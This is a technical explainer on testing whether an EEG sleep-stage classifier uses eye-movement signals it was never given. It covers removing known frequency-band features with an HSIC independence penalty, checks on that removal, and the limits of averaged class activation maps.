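# Removing a known feature to test whether a classifier uses a signal it was never given

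## What it means for a classifier to use a signal it was never given

A sleep laboratory records several electrical signals from a sleeper at once. Electrodes on the scalp record the electroencephalogram (EEG), the small voltages that brain activity produces, and electrodes beside the eyes record the electrooculogram (EOG), which changes when the eyes move. Specialists use these recordings to divide the night into sleep stages. One stage, rapid eye movement (REM) sleep, is named for its bursts of quick eye movements.

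A neural network can learn to tell REM sleep from other sleep using the EEG alone. A researcher may still suspect that it relies partly on eye movements, because a moving eye's electrical field spreads across the scalp and could leave a trace in the EEG. Beer, Eini-Porat and colleagues (2020) proposed a way to examine such suspicions in *Using deep networks for scientific discovery in physiological signals*. They trained a network that could not use certain EEG features already known to sleep researchers, then checked whether it responded when the eyes moved.

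### The network and its representation

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. In the sleep case, the input is a 30-second segment of EEG from two scalp channels, and the categories are REM and non-REM. Researchers collect many segments that a human specialist has already labeled with the correct category. Instead of writing the assignment rule by hand, they use a training procedure that gradually adjusts the program's numerical weights until its outputs mostly agree with the labels.

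Beer and colleagues used a convolutional network, a type that suits inputs with an order in time or space. The first layer slides short filters along the recording, and each later layer does the same with the previous layer's output. At every position, a filter computes a weighted sum of the few values under it. Its weights are the same everywhere, so it responds to a given waveform wherever the waveform occurs. The sleep network's twelfth layer outputs 512 curves, each spanning the segment. The network averages each curve over time, and the resulting 512 numbers are its representation of the segment. A final layer computes a weighted sum of these numbers as a score for each category, then converts the scores into probabilities.

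The weights in that last layer determine which parts of the representation affect the prediction. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) makes this point about networks that detect disease. A representation may contain information about a patient's sex, but that information has no effect on the diagnosis if the last layer combines the numbers in a way that cancels it out.

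### What "never given" means

A classifier was never given a signal if the signal is neither one of its input channels nor the label it learns to predict. The sleep network receives no EOG channel and is not trained to report eye movements. The input may still carry a trace of the signal, and the question of whether the classifier uses the signal arises only if it does.

There is a physical reason to expect eye movements to leave a trace in the EEG. The front and back of the eye differ in voltage, so the eyeball acts as an electrical dipole whose axis follows the gaze. According to *Combining EEG and eye tracking*, an eye rotation changes the recorded signal by an amount that depends on the rotation's size and direction. The review *Removal of Artifacts from EEG Signals* notes that the EOG is generally many times larger than the EEG, so even a small share of it reaching the scalp electrodes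 could matter.

The labels gave the network some information about eye movements. A technician assigned them under an older scoring standard, the Rechtschaffen and Kales rules. As summarized in *A transition-constrained discrete hidden Markov model for automatic sleep staging*, those rules list "episodic rapid eye movements" among the criteria for REM sleep, along with low-voltage, mixed-frequency EEG and slack chin muscles. Eye movements therefore influenced the labels, and training on those labels favors the use of any trace of eye movements in the EEG. But each label is a single word for 30 seconds of recording, and it doesn't show whether or when the eyes moved. Under the newer rules in *Technical notes for digital polysomnography recording in sleep medicine practice*, a scorer even keeps assigning REM to later segments without eye movements, as long as the EEG and muscle tone don't change.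 So the network was never given eye movements in the sense defined above.

The researcher needs to know when the signal occurred, though the network does not need this information. Beer and colleagues used the EOG only to find the times of rapid eye movements. A landmark is a time or place that the researcher finds in this way, independently of the classifier.

### Four claims

The statement that a network "uses eye movements" can shade into any of four claims:

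1. The input contains a trace of the signal.
2. The trace helps to predict the label.
3. Some network can be trained to use the trace.
4. This particular network uses the trace.

Each of the first three can be true while the one after it is false.

A trained network can retain information that does not help with its task. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of shapes with various textures and colors, varying the three properties independently, and trained networks to classify the images by one property. For a network that classifies shape, color is present in the input but does not help predict the correct label. A simple decoder could still recover the irrelevant properties from the trained networks with better-than-chance accuracy.

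Medicine provides a less clean case. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, a task radiologists generally believe to be almost impossible. The networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Models that had to predict race from the diagnostic labels alone scored between 0.52 and 0.61. The images therefore contain strong evidence of race, even though race is only weakly related to the diagnosis.

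Training can fail to find a helpful trace in the input. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) describes an experiment in which each input is a string of d zeros and ones, and the label is whether the number of ones at certain secretly chosen positions is odd or even. The input therefore determines the label exactly, and the network was large enough to compute any such rule, given the right weights. But training became harder as d grew, and at around d = 30 accuracy did not rise above chance in any reasonable time.

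*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) defines a measure of information that counts only what a specified family of models can extract from the data. Shannon's mutual information, the standard measure, does not account for how hard the information is to extract. By the same reasoning, showing that the eye-movement trace in the EEG is statistically related to REM sleep would not establish that a network of ordinary size, with an ordinary amount of data, can learn to use it.

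Sleep data show how hard it is to separate the claims in practice. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Causal-aware reliability assessment of single-channel EEG for transformer-based sleep staging*, trained networks on recordings from ten healthy people. With a single EEG channel from the center of the scalp (C4-A1), the F1 score for REM, which balances missed REM segments against false alarms and has a maximum of 100, was 52.1. Adding an EOG channel raised it to as much as 70.2. Eye movements clearly help to predict the label, and a network can use them when they are recorded at full strength in their own channel. The EEG-only network was missing some of that information, but the comparison does not show whether the trace in the EEG was too faint or the network failed to learn it. The frontal electrodes are closest to the eyes and should carry the strongest trace, yet the two frontal channels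 gave the lowest REM scores of the six EEG channels, 34.5 and 26.4. The sample is small, but this result is a reason not to infer use from the strength of a trace.

A classifier can ignore a signal that its architecture is able to learn. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) joined pairs of pictures, placing a handwritten zero above a photograph of a car for one class and a handwritten one above a photograph of a truck for the other. Either half is enough to identify the class. GoogLeNet, a standard image network, could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone. But when the researchers trained GoogLeNet and three other networks on the joined pictures, all four relied only on the digits. Randomly swapping the photographs had no effect on the networks' scores, while swapping the digits left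 the scores unrelated to the true class.

The swapping experiment also indicates what evidence for the fourth claim should look like. Su and Zhang (2026), in *Encoding, Decodability, and Use*, define use by intervention. A classifier f with input O uses a signal M if, for some two values m₁ and m₂,

P(f(O) | do(M = m₁)) ≠ P(f(O) | do(M = m₂)).

The expression do(M = m₁) means setting M to m₁ and leaving everything else alone, which differs from selecting cases where M already equals m₁. For the sleep network, the corresponding experiment would be to insert or erase the trace of an eye movement in an EEG segment and record whether the output changed. Finding higher REM scores in segments with more eye movements would not be enough, since those segments also differ in brain activity.

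### The test in outline

Beer and colleagues devised a test in which they remove a known feature, rather than the suspected signal, and examine what is left. In the sleep case, the test works as follows.

1. **Choose a known feature.** This is a quantity that people already compute from the input by a formula and that helps to predict the label. Beer and colleagues took the share of the EEG's power in each of four frequency bands, from slow delta waves (0.5 to 4 cycles per second) up to beta waves (12 to 30).
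2. **Train two networks.** The baseline network gets ordinary training. For the constrained network, the researcher adds an independence penalty to the loss, the quantity that training tries to make small. The penalty grows with the statistical dependence between the representation and the known feature.
3. **Check the removal.** A second model tries to predict the known feature from the constrained network's representation, and it should fail. Another model tries to predict the label from the same representation. It should still succeed to some degree, or there is nothing left to study.
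4. **Find the landmarks.** The researcher locates the rapid eye movements in the EOG.
5. **Examine the activity at the landmarks.** For each segment the researcher computes a class activation map, here a curve showing how much each moment adds to the score for REM, then lines the curves up on the eye movements and averages them. A rise at the landmark that appears or remains after the removal is a residual peak.

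Beer and colleagues did find such a peak in the constrained network, where the baseline network's average curve showed only noise.

The procedure assumes that a strong known feature may mask a weaker cue. Shah and colleagues provide the most direct support. They built artificial data in which one numeric feature separated the two classes perfectly with a single threshold, while each of the other features separated them just as well but needed several thresholds. Networks relied exclusively on the single-threshold feature. When the researchers removed it, networks trained on the same amount of data learned to use the others and reached 100% accuracy. Networks still preferred the simple feature when it was noisy, scoring about 95% on new examples although the other features would have allowed a perfect score.

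An easy feature does not always mask a difficult one, however. In Hermann and Lampinen's experiments, a network relied more on an easy feature that matched the label 80% of the time than on a difficult one that matched it 90% of the time, but switched to the difficult feature when the easy one became less reliable. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) explains such choices as a trade-off in which a network uses a complex feature only if it improves predictions enough to justify a more complex rule. More training data shifts the balance toward complex features. Whether the power in the frequency bands masks eye movements may therefore depend on how many nights of sleep the network trained on.

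A network can also use a weaker cue that is hard to detect. In the experiments of *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), networks learned to report both an easy and a hard feature, but the easy one accounted for far more of the variation in the representation. A residual peak after removing a dominant feature could therefore mean that the baseline network was already using the weaker cue, or that the removal led a new network to use a cue that the baseline network did not.

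Two more familiar procedures resemble this test. One deletes part of the input, as Gichoya and colleagues did when they blanked out patches of X-rays. That suits information found in a particular part of the input. But the power in a frequency band is a property of the whole 30 seconds, and filtering out the band would also damage any eye-movement trace at the same frequencies.

The other method, usually called probing, is to train a model to predict the suspected signal from the representation. Glocker and colleagues consider success at this necessary but not sufficient to show that a classifier uses the signal, because the representation may contain information that does not affect the prediction. The class activation map includes the last layer's weights, so information about eye movements that did not affect the REM score would not by itself produce a peak.

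## Training a network to exclude a known feature

Unlike the baseline network, the constrained network has an independence penalty in its loss and receives the known feature directly at its final layer. *Deep Networks for Scientific Discovery*, a blog post about the method, describes these changes as part of a repeated search. A researcher trains a network without constraints, uses its activation maps to identify a useful feature, then excludes that feature and trains again, repeating the process until no more useful features can be found in the recordings.

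Each training example i has a raw signal xᵢ, such as a 30-second EEG segment, and a label yᵢ. A fixed formula computes the known features fᵢ from xᵢ. In the sleep case these are four numbers, one for each frequency band. The network computes its representation gᵢ, a list of 512 numbers, from the same xᵢ. Beer and colleagues train it to minimize

λ · HSIC(f, g) + Σᵢ CrossEntropy(ŷᵢ, yᵢ).

Here ŷᵢ stands for the predicted probabilities. The cross-entropy of an example is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gives to the correct category, so it falls as predictions improve. HSIC(f, g) is the independence penalty, defined below, and λ sets its weight. Since f is a function of x, the input still contains all the information about f. The penalty just raises the loss when g carries that information.

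### The independence penalty

Covariance would be too weak a penalty because it detects only linear relations. Suppose f takes the values −1, 0 and 1 equally often, and g = f². Their covariance is zero, even though g reveals whether f is 0. The Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC) also detects nonlinear relations. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, explain it through pairs of smooth functions, one for each variable, that make a nonlinear relation nearly linear. In the example, squaring f does this. HSIC is the sum of the squared covariances over a full set of such pairs. According to *Robust Learning with the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion* (2019), HSIC is zero exactly when the variables are independent, provided that they stay within a closed and bounded range and the kernels are rich enough.

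A kernel is a formula for the similarity of two points, and it makes an explicit search through functions unnecessary. Beer and colleagues use the Gaussian kernel for both variables:

Kᵢⱼ = exp(−‖fᵢ − fⱼ‖² / σ_f²) and Lᵢⱼ = exp(−‖gᵢ − gⱼ‖² / σ_g²).

The double bars denote ordinary distance, and each σ is a width that determines how close two points must be to count as similar. Identical points have similarity 1, and the value approaches 0 as points move apart. (The formula in the original paper lacks the minus sign.) The estimate of HSIC is then

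HSIC(f, g) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)².

In this formula, n is the number of examples in the batch, the group that the network processes in one training step. K and L are n-by-n tables of similarities. H is the centering matrix, with 1 − 1/n on its diagonal and −1/n everywhere else. Multiplying a table by H on both sides makes every row and column average zero. The trace, tr, is the sum of the diagonal entries. The whole expression equals the sum of the products of matching entries in the two centered tables, divided by (n − 1)². It is large when examples that are similar in f are also similar in g. *Unlearning Evaluation through Subset Statistical Independence* (2026) uses the same estimator, also with a Gaussian kernel by default.

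Four examples are enough to show how HSIC works. Suppose f = (0, 0, 1, 1) and both widths are 1. Two examples with the same f have similarity 1, and two with different f have similarity e⁻¹, or about 0.37. After centering, these become +0.316 and −0.316. If g = f, the table for g is identical to the table for f, so each of the 16 products of matching entries is 0.316², or about 0.1. They sum to 1.6, and dividing by 9 gives an HSIC of about 0.18. If g = (0, 1, 0, 1), each value of g occurs once with f = 0 and once with f = 1, so g gives no information about f. The two tables then agree in sign at eight positions and disagree at the other eight, so the products cancel and HSIC is 0.

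HSIC depends on the kernel widths. For example, g = (0, 0, 0.1, 0.1) still determines f completely, but with the width at 1, the kernel gives nearly the same value for every pair of entries in g, and HSIC drops to about 0.003. Training could therefore satisfy the penalty by shrinking g without removing any information about f. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) use an HSIC penalty to remove gender or race from language models' representations of text. In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, they prove that with fixed widths, scaling down any representation drives HSIC toward zero while its information stays the same.

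Beer and colleagues set each width to the median distance between pairs of points. In the example, this gives the shrunken g a width of 0.1, which brings HSIC back to 0.18. They calculate the width for f once, before training. The representation changes at every step, so they update its width with a moving average of the current median and the previous width. Simai and colleagues also use the median distance, and they rescale every representation to length 1 before computing the penalty.

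A small batch gives only a rough estimate of dependence. According to *Learning Representations for Independence Testing* (2024), this type of estimator has a bias of order 1/m for m examples. With a batch of 32, the estimate for two balanced lists of zeros and ones in random order averages about 0.003 instead of 0, while the estimate for identical lists is 0.11. Beer and colleagues used batches of 32, whereas Simai and colleagues used 16,384. A single batch of 32 is too small to distinguish a weak dependence from none, so a low penalty during training does not establish that removal worked.

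### Why the final layer also receives the known feature

Known features are usually strong predictors of the label. If g were the only route to the output, the two parts of the loss would pull in opposite directions: copying f into g would lower the cross-entropy and raise the penalty. Beer and colleagues avoid much of this conflict by joining f to g just before the final layer. The score for a category c becomes

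s_c = w_c · g + v_c · f + b_c,

where w_c and v_c are lists of weights and b_c is a constant. The final layer can now use f through v_c at no cost, so a copy of f inside g adds nothing to the prediction. Beer and colleagues found that without this step they could not obtain both reasonable accuracy and sufficient independence.

Simai and colleagues use the same idea. Their network compresses a text representation into a code of 512 numbers, then reconstructs the representation from that code. They give the gender or race label to the half of the network that does the reconstruction, so the code doesn't have to contain the label.

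However, the final layer combines the known features in a weighted sum, which can only rise or fall steadily with each one. If REM sleep were most likely at intermediate power in some frequency band, a squared copy of that power inside g would still improve the predictions, and only the penalty would keep it out.

Joining f to g also means that the network's accuracy doesn't measure how informative g is. A constrained network that classifies well may be relying entirely on f, so measuring what g contributes requires testing g by itself.

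### How strong to make the penalty

HSIC and cross-entropy are on different scales, so λ has no natural value. For the heart recordings, in which the network detects an irregular rhythm called atrial fibrillation, Beer and colleagues set λ to 500. HSIC values are small, so this is less extreme than it sounds. In a batch of 32 where f is half zeros and half ones and g is a perfect copy, HSIC is about 0.11 and the penalty is about 53. A network that ignored the label and gave both categories equal probability would have a cross-entropy of 0.69 per example, or about 22 for the whole batch, so its loss would be lower than that of a network that fully copied f.

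Training on the sleep recordings began with a warm start of 20 epochs (passes through the training data) and used a fixed ratio of 0.25 between the two parts of the loss. Keeping this ratio constant means λ must rise whenever HSIC shrinks faster than the cross-entropy, which prevents the penalty from fading as the dependence becomes small. The penalty was therefore applied differently in the heart and sleep networks, so a difference between their results may not come from the signals.

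A penalty that is too weak leaves f in the representation, while one that is too strong can also remove information about the label. Some loss may be unavoidable. Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, show that accuracy and independence can conflict when the label depends on the removed feature. Simai and colleagues tested how penalty weight and training length affected a network trained on short biographies to remove gender and keep profession. With their usual setting, a weight of 5 and 500 epochs, a separate classifier identified gender 54.7% of the time, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender, and profession accuracy was 72.3%. When training stopped after 200 epochs, gender accuracy was 60.4% and profession accuracy was 76.3%. Training was therefore still removing gender long after the network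 had learned to predict profession, so a researcher who stops when label accuracy levels off may stop too early.

### Three checks

Beer and colleagues check three things before they look for a peak.

The known features f must predict the label, since there would be little point in excluding features that don't help a classifier. But the fact that they predict the label doesn't show that the baseline network relied on them. A network may not use a helpful cue, just as GoogLeNet didn't use the photographs when digits were available.

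A model must also fail to predict the known features from g. This is the removal check. Beer and colleagues train another network that takes g as its input and outputs every entry of f at once. They measure its success on new examples by R², which they describe as a squared correlation. Some of their values are negative, which a squared correlation cannot be, so the measure behaves like the coefficient of determination:

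R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean).

An R² of 1 means perfect prediction, 0 means no improvement on always guessing the mean, and a negative value means a worse prediction than that guess. R² is averaged over the entries of f and compared with the value for a baseline network trained with λ = 0. This comparison is necessary because a low R² doesn't show that the penalty worked if f was equally hard to predict from the baseline network.

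Averaging R² across features can hide a failure. If R² is 0.6 for the power in one frequency band and −0.2 for each of the other three, the average is 0, although g still contains a good deal of information about the first band. The penalty can miss a similar failure, because the kernel for f depends only on the overall distance between two lists of features. A feature that varies little contributes little to that distance, so a representation can depend on it without increasing the penalty much. Reporting R² separately for each feature would reveal the problem with no extra work.

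Even a separate R² of zero for every feature would not prove independence. In the earlier example, where f is −1, 0 or 1 and g = f², the best guess for f is 0 whatever the value of g, so no predictor can reach an R² above zero, even though g determines whether f is 0. HSIC detects this kind of relation, so it would be worth computing again on a large set of new examples after training.

How much of a removed feature can be recovered also depends on the model used to predict it. Simai and colleagues removed information about the writer's race, as labeled from dialect, from representations of tweets, then tried to recover the label with three types of model. A four-layer neural network was correct 52.9% of the time, close to the 50.1% expected from guessing, and that result alone would have made the removal look nearly complete. A support vector machine reached 56.0%, and a method that looks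 up the most similar examples reached 57.3%.

The check is also limited to f exactly as the formula defines it, whichever model is used. A representation could be independent of the total power in the beta band and still contain information about the power in a narrow part of that band, or about when the power rises within the 30 seconds. Both are closely related to a known feature, and either could support a prediction without information from eye movements.

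Finally, g must still predict the label by itself. To test this, Beer and colleagues train the constrained network on one set of recordings and apply it to a second. They then train a plain three-layer network to predict the label from g on the second set and measure its accuracy on a third. The separate sets matter because a representation may be tuned to the recordings it was trained on, which would make g look more informative than it is.

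The check requires only that the accuracy exceed chance. When one category is more common, chance has to mean the accuracy of always choosing that category, which can be well above 50%. More importantly, the check doesn't identify the source of the accuracy, which could be eye movements, some other feature of the EEG, or a remnant of f that the removal check missed. The check also doesn't show that the constrained network's final layer uses the information in g, because the three-layer network learns its own way of extracting that information.

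### Other ways to remove a feature

Adversarial training is the main alternative to a penalty such as HSIC. A second classifier, the adversary, learns to predict the unwanted feature from the representation while the main network trains. A gradient reversal layer between them flips the sign of the adversary's training signal before it reaches the main network, so the main network updates in the direction that makes the adversary's predictions worse. The drawback is that this trains the representation only against that one adversary at its current stage of training. Beer and colleagues' penalty needs no additional model.

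In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) compared adversarial training with several explicit penalties. They built training sets in which the label and an unwanted feature matched in 95% of images. The unwanted feature was the thickness of handwritten digits, the patient's sex in chest X-rays, or an artificial filter on retinal scans. After training, they tried to predict the unwanted feature from the part of the representation that served the main task, using the 30 most similar examples. The table gives the accuracy of these predictions in percent, where 50 would mean complete removal as far as this method can detect.

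| Training method | Digits: thickness | Chest X-rays: sex | Retinal scans: filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 80 | 85 | 84 |
| Adversarial | 59 | 69 | 76 |
| Distance correlation | 64 | 76 | 77 |
| Mutual information | 48 | 52 | 53 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy | 72 | 82 | 88 |

Adversarial training removed only part of the feature. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) reports the same pattern. The adversary's predictions became less correlated with the true attributes during training, but a new classifier could still recover the attributes afterward. An explicit penalty on distance correlation, which like HSIC is zero only under independence, left more of the feature in place than adversarial training did in all three cases. Combining the penalty with a rebalanced training set lowered the figures to between 52 and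 55.

Müller and Berens split the representation into one part for the main task and one for the unwanted feature, and used maximum mean discrepancy as a penalty to make the two parts follow the same distribution. This probably explains the penalty's poor results, because two identical parts would satisfy it perfectly while being completely dependent.

Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, apply the same measure in a way that does correspond to independence. They look for a projection that gives the representation the same distribution for every value of the unwanted feature. They still describe removing non-linear traces as largely an open problem. Akbari and colleagues tested earlier methods on language models' representations and found that even the best left gender or race recoverable at 8 to 14 percentage points above chance. With their own method, which minimizes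 HSIC in repeated rounds, recovery was close to chance.

Even when a feature can be predicted from a representation only about as well as chance, the representation may still depend on it. Simai and colleagues tested their representations of tweets for dependence on race by comparing the measured HSIC, a measure of statistical dependence, with its values after randomly reshuffling the race labels. At a threshold of 5%, about one test in 20 should find a dependence even if there were none. With 1,000 examples per test, none of the 20 tests on either of two datasets found any. With 5,000 examples, 13 of 20 did on one dataset and 10 of 20 on the other. HSIC had fallen at least 67-fold, so the remaining dependence was real but very small. A removal check on a modest number of recordings can therefore support the claim that little of f remains, but not that none does.

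Removing a feature thoroughly can also remove information related to it, as Simai and colleagues found with artificial data. Each example had three hidden quantities, and the feature to be removed was related to the first with an adjustable strength. The penalty held recovery of the feature at chance throughout. The representation kept the two unrelated quantities almost intact but lost more of the first as its relation to the removed feature grew stronger. The same could happen in the sleep experiment. Eye movements and the power in the frequency bands both change with the stage of sleep, so a penalty that removes the band power may also remove part of the eye-movement trace.

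## What a peak in an activation map shows

The checks on the constrained network treat each 30-second segment as a whole, so they can show that the representation helps predict REM sleep, but not which moments of the recording matter. Beer and colleagues use the class activation map to identify those moments.

### How the map divides a class score

*Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2015) introduced the class activation map for photographs. The map works for any network that averages the output of its last convolutional layer over all positions and then takes a weighted sum of those averages. *Towards Understanding ECG Rhythm Classification Using Convolutional Neural Networks and Attention Mappings* (Goodfellow, Goodwin and colleagues, 2018) adapted the map to heart recordings by replacing positions in an image with moments in time. Beer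 and colleagues use that version.

Let aₖ(t) be the output of channel k at time step t, and let T be the number of time steps. Each of the 512 numbers in the representation is the average of one channel:

gₖ = (1/T) Σₜ aₖ(t).

Putting this average into the first term of the constrained network's score, w_c · g + v_c · f + b_c, and changing the order of the sums gives

w_c · g = (1/T) Σₜ M_c(t), where M_c(t) = Σₖ w_cₖ aₖ(t).

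The curve M_c is the class activation map. Its average is exactly what the representation adds to the score. The map leaves out the constant b_c and, more importantly, everything the known features add through v_c · f.

To illustrate the calculation, suppose a network has two channels and four time steps, with weights of 2 and −1 for REM and 2 and 1 for non-REM.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Average |
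|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Channel 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| REM map | −2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Non-REM map | 2 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| REM map minus non-REM map | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

The two averages in the representation are both 1, so the representation adds 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 to the REM score. The REM map also averages 1, and it has a clear peak at step 3.

That peak has no effect on the prediction. The probabilities depend only on the difference between the two scores, and step 3 raises both scores equally. In this example the network favors non-REM because of steps 1 and 2, where the REM map is low. The difference between the two maps shows what moves the prediction, and computing it takes no extra training.

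### Aligning, rescaling and averaging

Individual maps can be hard to read. Goodfellow and colleagues examined hundreds of them for normal heart rhythm and found a shape that repeated from beat to beat but did not match what doctors look for. In particular, it did not single out the P-wave, the small wave before the main spike of each heartbeat. In atrial fibrillation, where P-waves are missing, the map appeared highest in the longest gaps before the main spike. They suggest that the absence of a P-wave may be most evident there, which would mean that a high value can mark a missing feature as well as a present one.

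Beer and colleagues combine many maps into one curve. *Deep Networks for Scientific Discovery* lists three steps:

1. Align the maps on the landmark, so that time zero is the moment of an eye movement or the main spike of a heartbeat.
2. Rescale each map to the range from 0 to 1.
3. Average the rescaled maps over the whole test set.

Alignment and averaging bring out activity that keeps a fixed time relation to the landmark. Activity at unrelated times mostly averages out. Rescaling prevents a few segments with very large values from dominating the average, but it also discards information. The usual formula replaces each value M(t) by

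(M(t) − min M) / (max M − min M),

where the minimum and maximum come from that map alone. Three quite different maps can then become identical.

| Map | Values | Average contribution to the score | Values after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −2, 0, 6, 0 | 1 | 0, 0.25, 1, 0.25 |
| Divided by 1,000 | −0.002, 0, 0.006, 0 | 0.001 | 0, 0.25, 1, 0.25 |
| Lowered by 10 | −12, −10, −4, −10 | −9 | 0, 0.25, 1, 0.25 |

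The second map has almost no effect on the score. In the third, every moment lowers the REM score, and the peak is the moment that lowers it least. The problem matters more for the constrained network than for the baseline, because the known features have their own route to the output. If those features add 3 to the REM score and the representation adds 0.001, the rescaled map can still have a peak of full height.

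Averaging after rescaling can even reverse the direction of an effect. For example, ten eye movements might have maps that are zero everywhere except at the landmark, where the value is 0.01 in nine maps and −5 in the tenth. The average contribution at the landmark is −0.491, so eye movements lower the REM score on balance. Rescaling turns each 0.01 into 1 and the −5 into 0, so the averaged curve peaks at 0.9 at the landmark and is 0.1 elsewhere.

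A single extreme value causes the opposite problem. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) warns that outliers can make a rescaled map uninformative. If the original map in the table had a fifth value of 100 from a burst of noise, the rescaled value of its current peak, 6, would fall from 1 to about 0.08.

The averaged curve also has no natural zero. Noise that is equally likely to go up or down averages 0.5 at every moment after rescaling. Only a rise above the surrounding curve is informative, and its units differ from map to map. *Deep Networks for Scientific Discovery* interprets high activation at the start of an event as importance for the task, which is more than a rescaled curve can show. Plotting the average of the original maps next to the rescaled average would show both sign and size, because the original values are in the units of the class score.

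### Output position and input position

The map assigns parts of the score to positions in the network's output. To link a peak to an eye movement, the researcher must also assume that an output position reflects the input at the same moment. Zhou and colleagues matched output positions to parts of an image by "simply upsampling" the map to the image's size. Goodfellow and colleagues similarly stretched 2,250 output values over 18,000 samples of a heart recording. Stretching makes the map as long as the recording but doesn't establish that the two correspond moment by moment.

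How far they could differ depends on the receptive field, the stretch of input that can influence one output position. Its size follows from the sleep network's layer settings, which Beer and colleagues list in their appendix. The figures below are calculated from that list, and the paper does not report them.

- The first convolution covers 3 samples and moves 2 samples at a time. One step in any later layer therefore corresponds to 2 samples of EEG.
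- Nine blocks follow, with dilations of 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 512. A dilated filter skips values: with a kernel of 3 and a dilation of d, it combines the current value with those d steps before and after. This widens the receptive field by 2d steps, or 4d samples. The nine dilations sum to 1,022, so the blocks add 4,088 samples.
- Two ordinary convolutions add 4 samples each.

The total is 3 + 4,088 + 8 = 4,099 samples, or about 51 seconds at 80 samples per second. A segment lasts only 30 seconds, so every output position in its middle 21 seconds can depend on the whole segment. A peak at the moment of an eye movement could in principle depend on EEG from 10 seconds earlier.

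Aligning many events reduces this uncertainty without removing it. Except near the ends of a segment, the network responds to a waveform the same way wherever it occurs, so a peak in the average must come from something that tends to occur at a fixed time relative to the landmark, though not necessarily at the same moment. For example, a filter with a dilation of 64 that puts all its weight on the earliest of its three inputs copies the signal from 64 steps before, which delays the response by 128 samples, or 1.6 seconds. Ordinary training does little to prevent such delays, because a shifted response has nearly the same average over time. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* makes the same point about images, where training rewards only the combined prediction and so does not guarantee that each position describes the input beneath it.

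A peak at the landmark may come from a waveform that regularly precedes or follows the eye movement. A response to the eye movement may also appear a second or two away from the landmark, leaving no peak there.

Experiments on images show that displacement occurs. In *FAME*, Zhang and Günther (2026) altered a picture step by step to suppress the activation at one output position, then recorded which pixels had changed. In a 101-layer network given a photograph of a bear, some positions depended on a small part of the animal, such as an ear, while others depended on much of its body and the background. In face recognition, output positions in a shallower network depended on roughly the expected areas. In deeper networks, positions along the top edge of the output depended on the center of the face.

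Dilation can also change the shape of a map. According to *Smoothed Dilated Convolutions for Improved Dense Prediction* (2018), when successive dilations share a common factor, as 2, 4 and 8 do, neighboring outputs depend on completely separate inputs. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* describes the resulting checkerboard pattern in activation maps from DeepLab, an image network with dilated filters. The pattern appears even when the picture contains one object in one place. The sleep network's dilations all share the factor 2, so small ripples in its maps may not correspond to anything in the EEG, although its two final convolutions mix neighboring values again and should soften the pattern.

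The match may also be closer than 51 seconds suggests. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes the theoretical receptive field, which includes every input that could affect the output, from the effective one, which includes only inputs with a noticeable effect. Central inputs usually matter more because they reach the output through many more paths than those at the edge. In a network that labeled street scenes, the theoretical field was 505 pixels across, while the effective field was about 100 pixels across before training and nearly 150 after it. Zhou and colleagues also found that activation maps could locate objects in photographs fairly well, even though the network was trained without the objects' locations. Their best result had an error rate of 37.1%, compared with 34.2% for an older network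 trained with the locations.

Even this smaller spread of influence may still be large in the sleep network. Luo and colleagues calculate the spread by adding up what each layer contributes. If all filter weights are equal, the same reasoning gives the sleep network a standard deviation of about 12 seconds on either side of a position. Trained weights could concentrate the influence much more narrowly, so this number is only a reference point.

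The actual spread is easy to measure. Luo and colleagues compute how much the output at one position changes when each input value changes slightly. A researcher could do this for the map value at the peak and average the result over many eye movements. This would show whether the influential part of the EEG lies within a fraction of a second of the movement or extends over half the segment.

Disturbing the recording directly would measure both the location and the size of an effect. Dai, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Data-Adaptive Discriminative Feature Localization with Statistically Guaranteed Interpretation*, compare a classifier's average loss on intact inputs with its loss after a selected part of each input has changed:

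R² = 1 − (loss on intact inputs) / (loss on disturbed inputs).

If the loss rises from 0.30 to 0.60 when the researcher disturbs the EEG around each eye movement, R² is 0.5. If it rises only to 0.31, R² is about 0.03, even if the rescaled peak is tall. The result depends on how the researcher disturbs the signal. Zhang and Günther point out that covering part of an image with a black square creates sharp edges, which a network may mistake for features of some class. Cutting a gap into an EEG could have a similar effect, so the researcher would need to compare the loss with that from disturbing equally long stretches at other times.

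### Shifting the event times

Beer and colleagues test whether a peak depends on the timing of the events by shifting the event times at random and averaging the maps again. If the network's activity is tied to the events, the shifts should flatten the peak.

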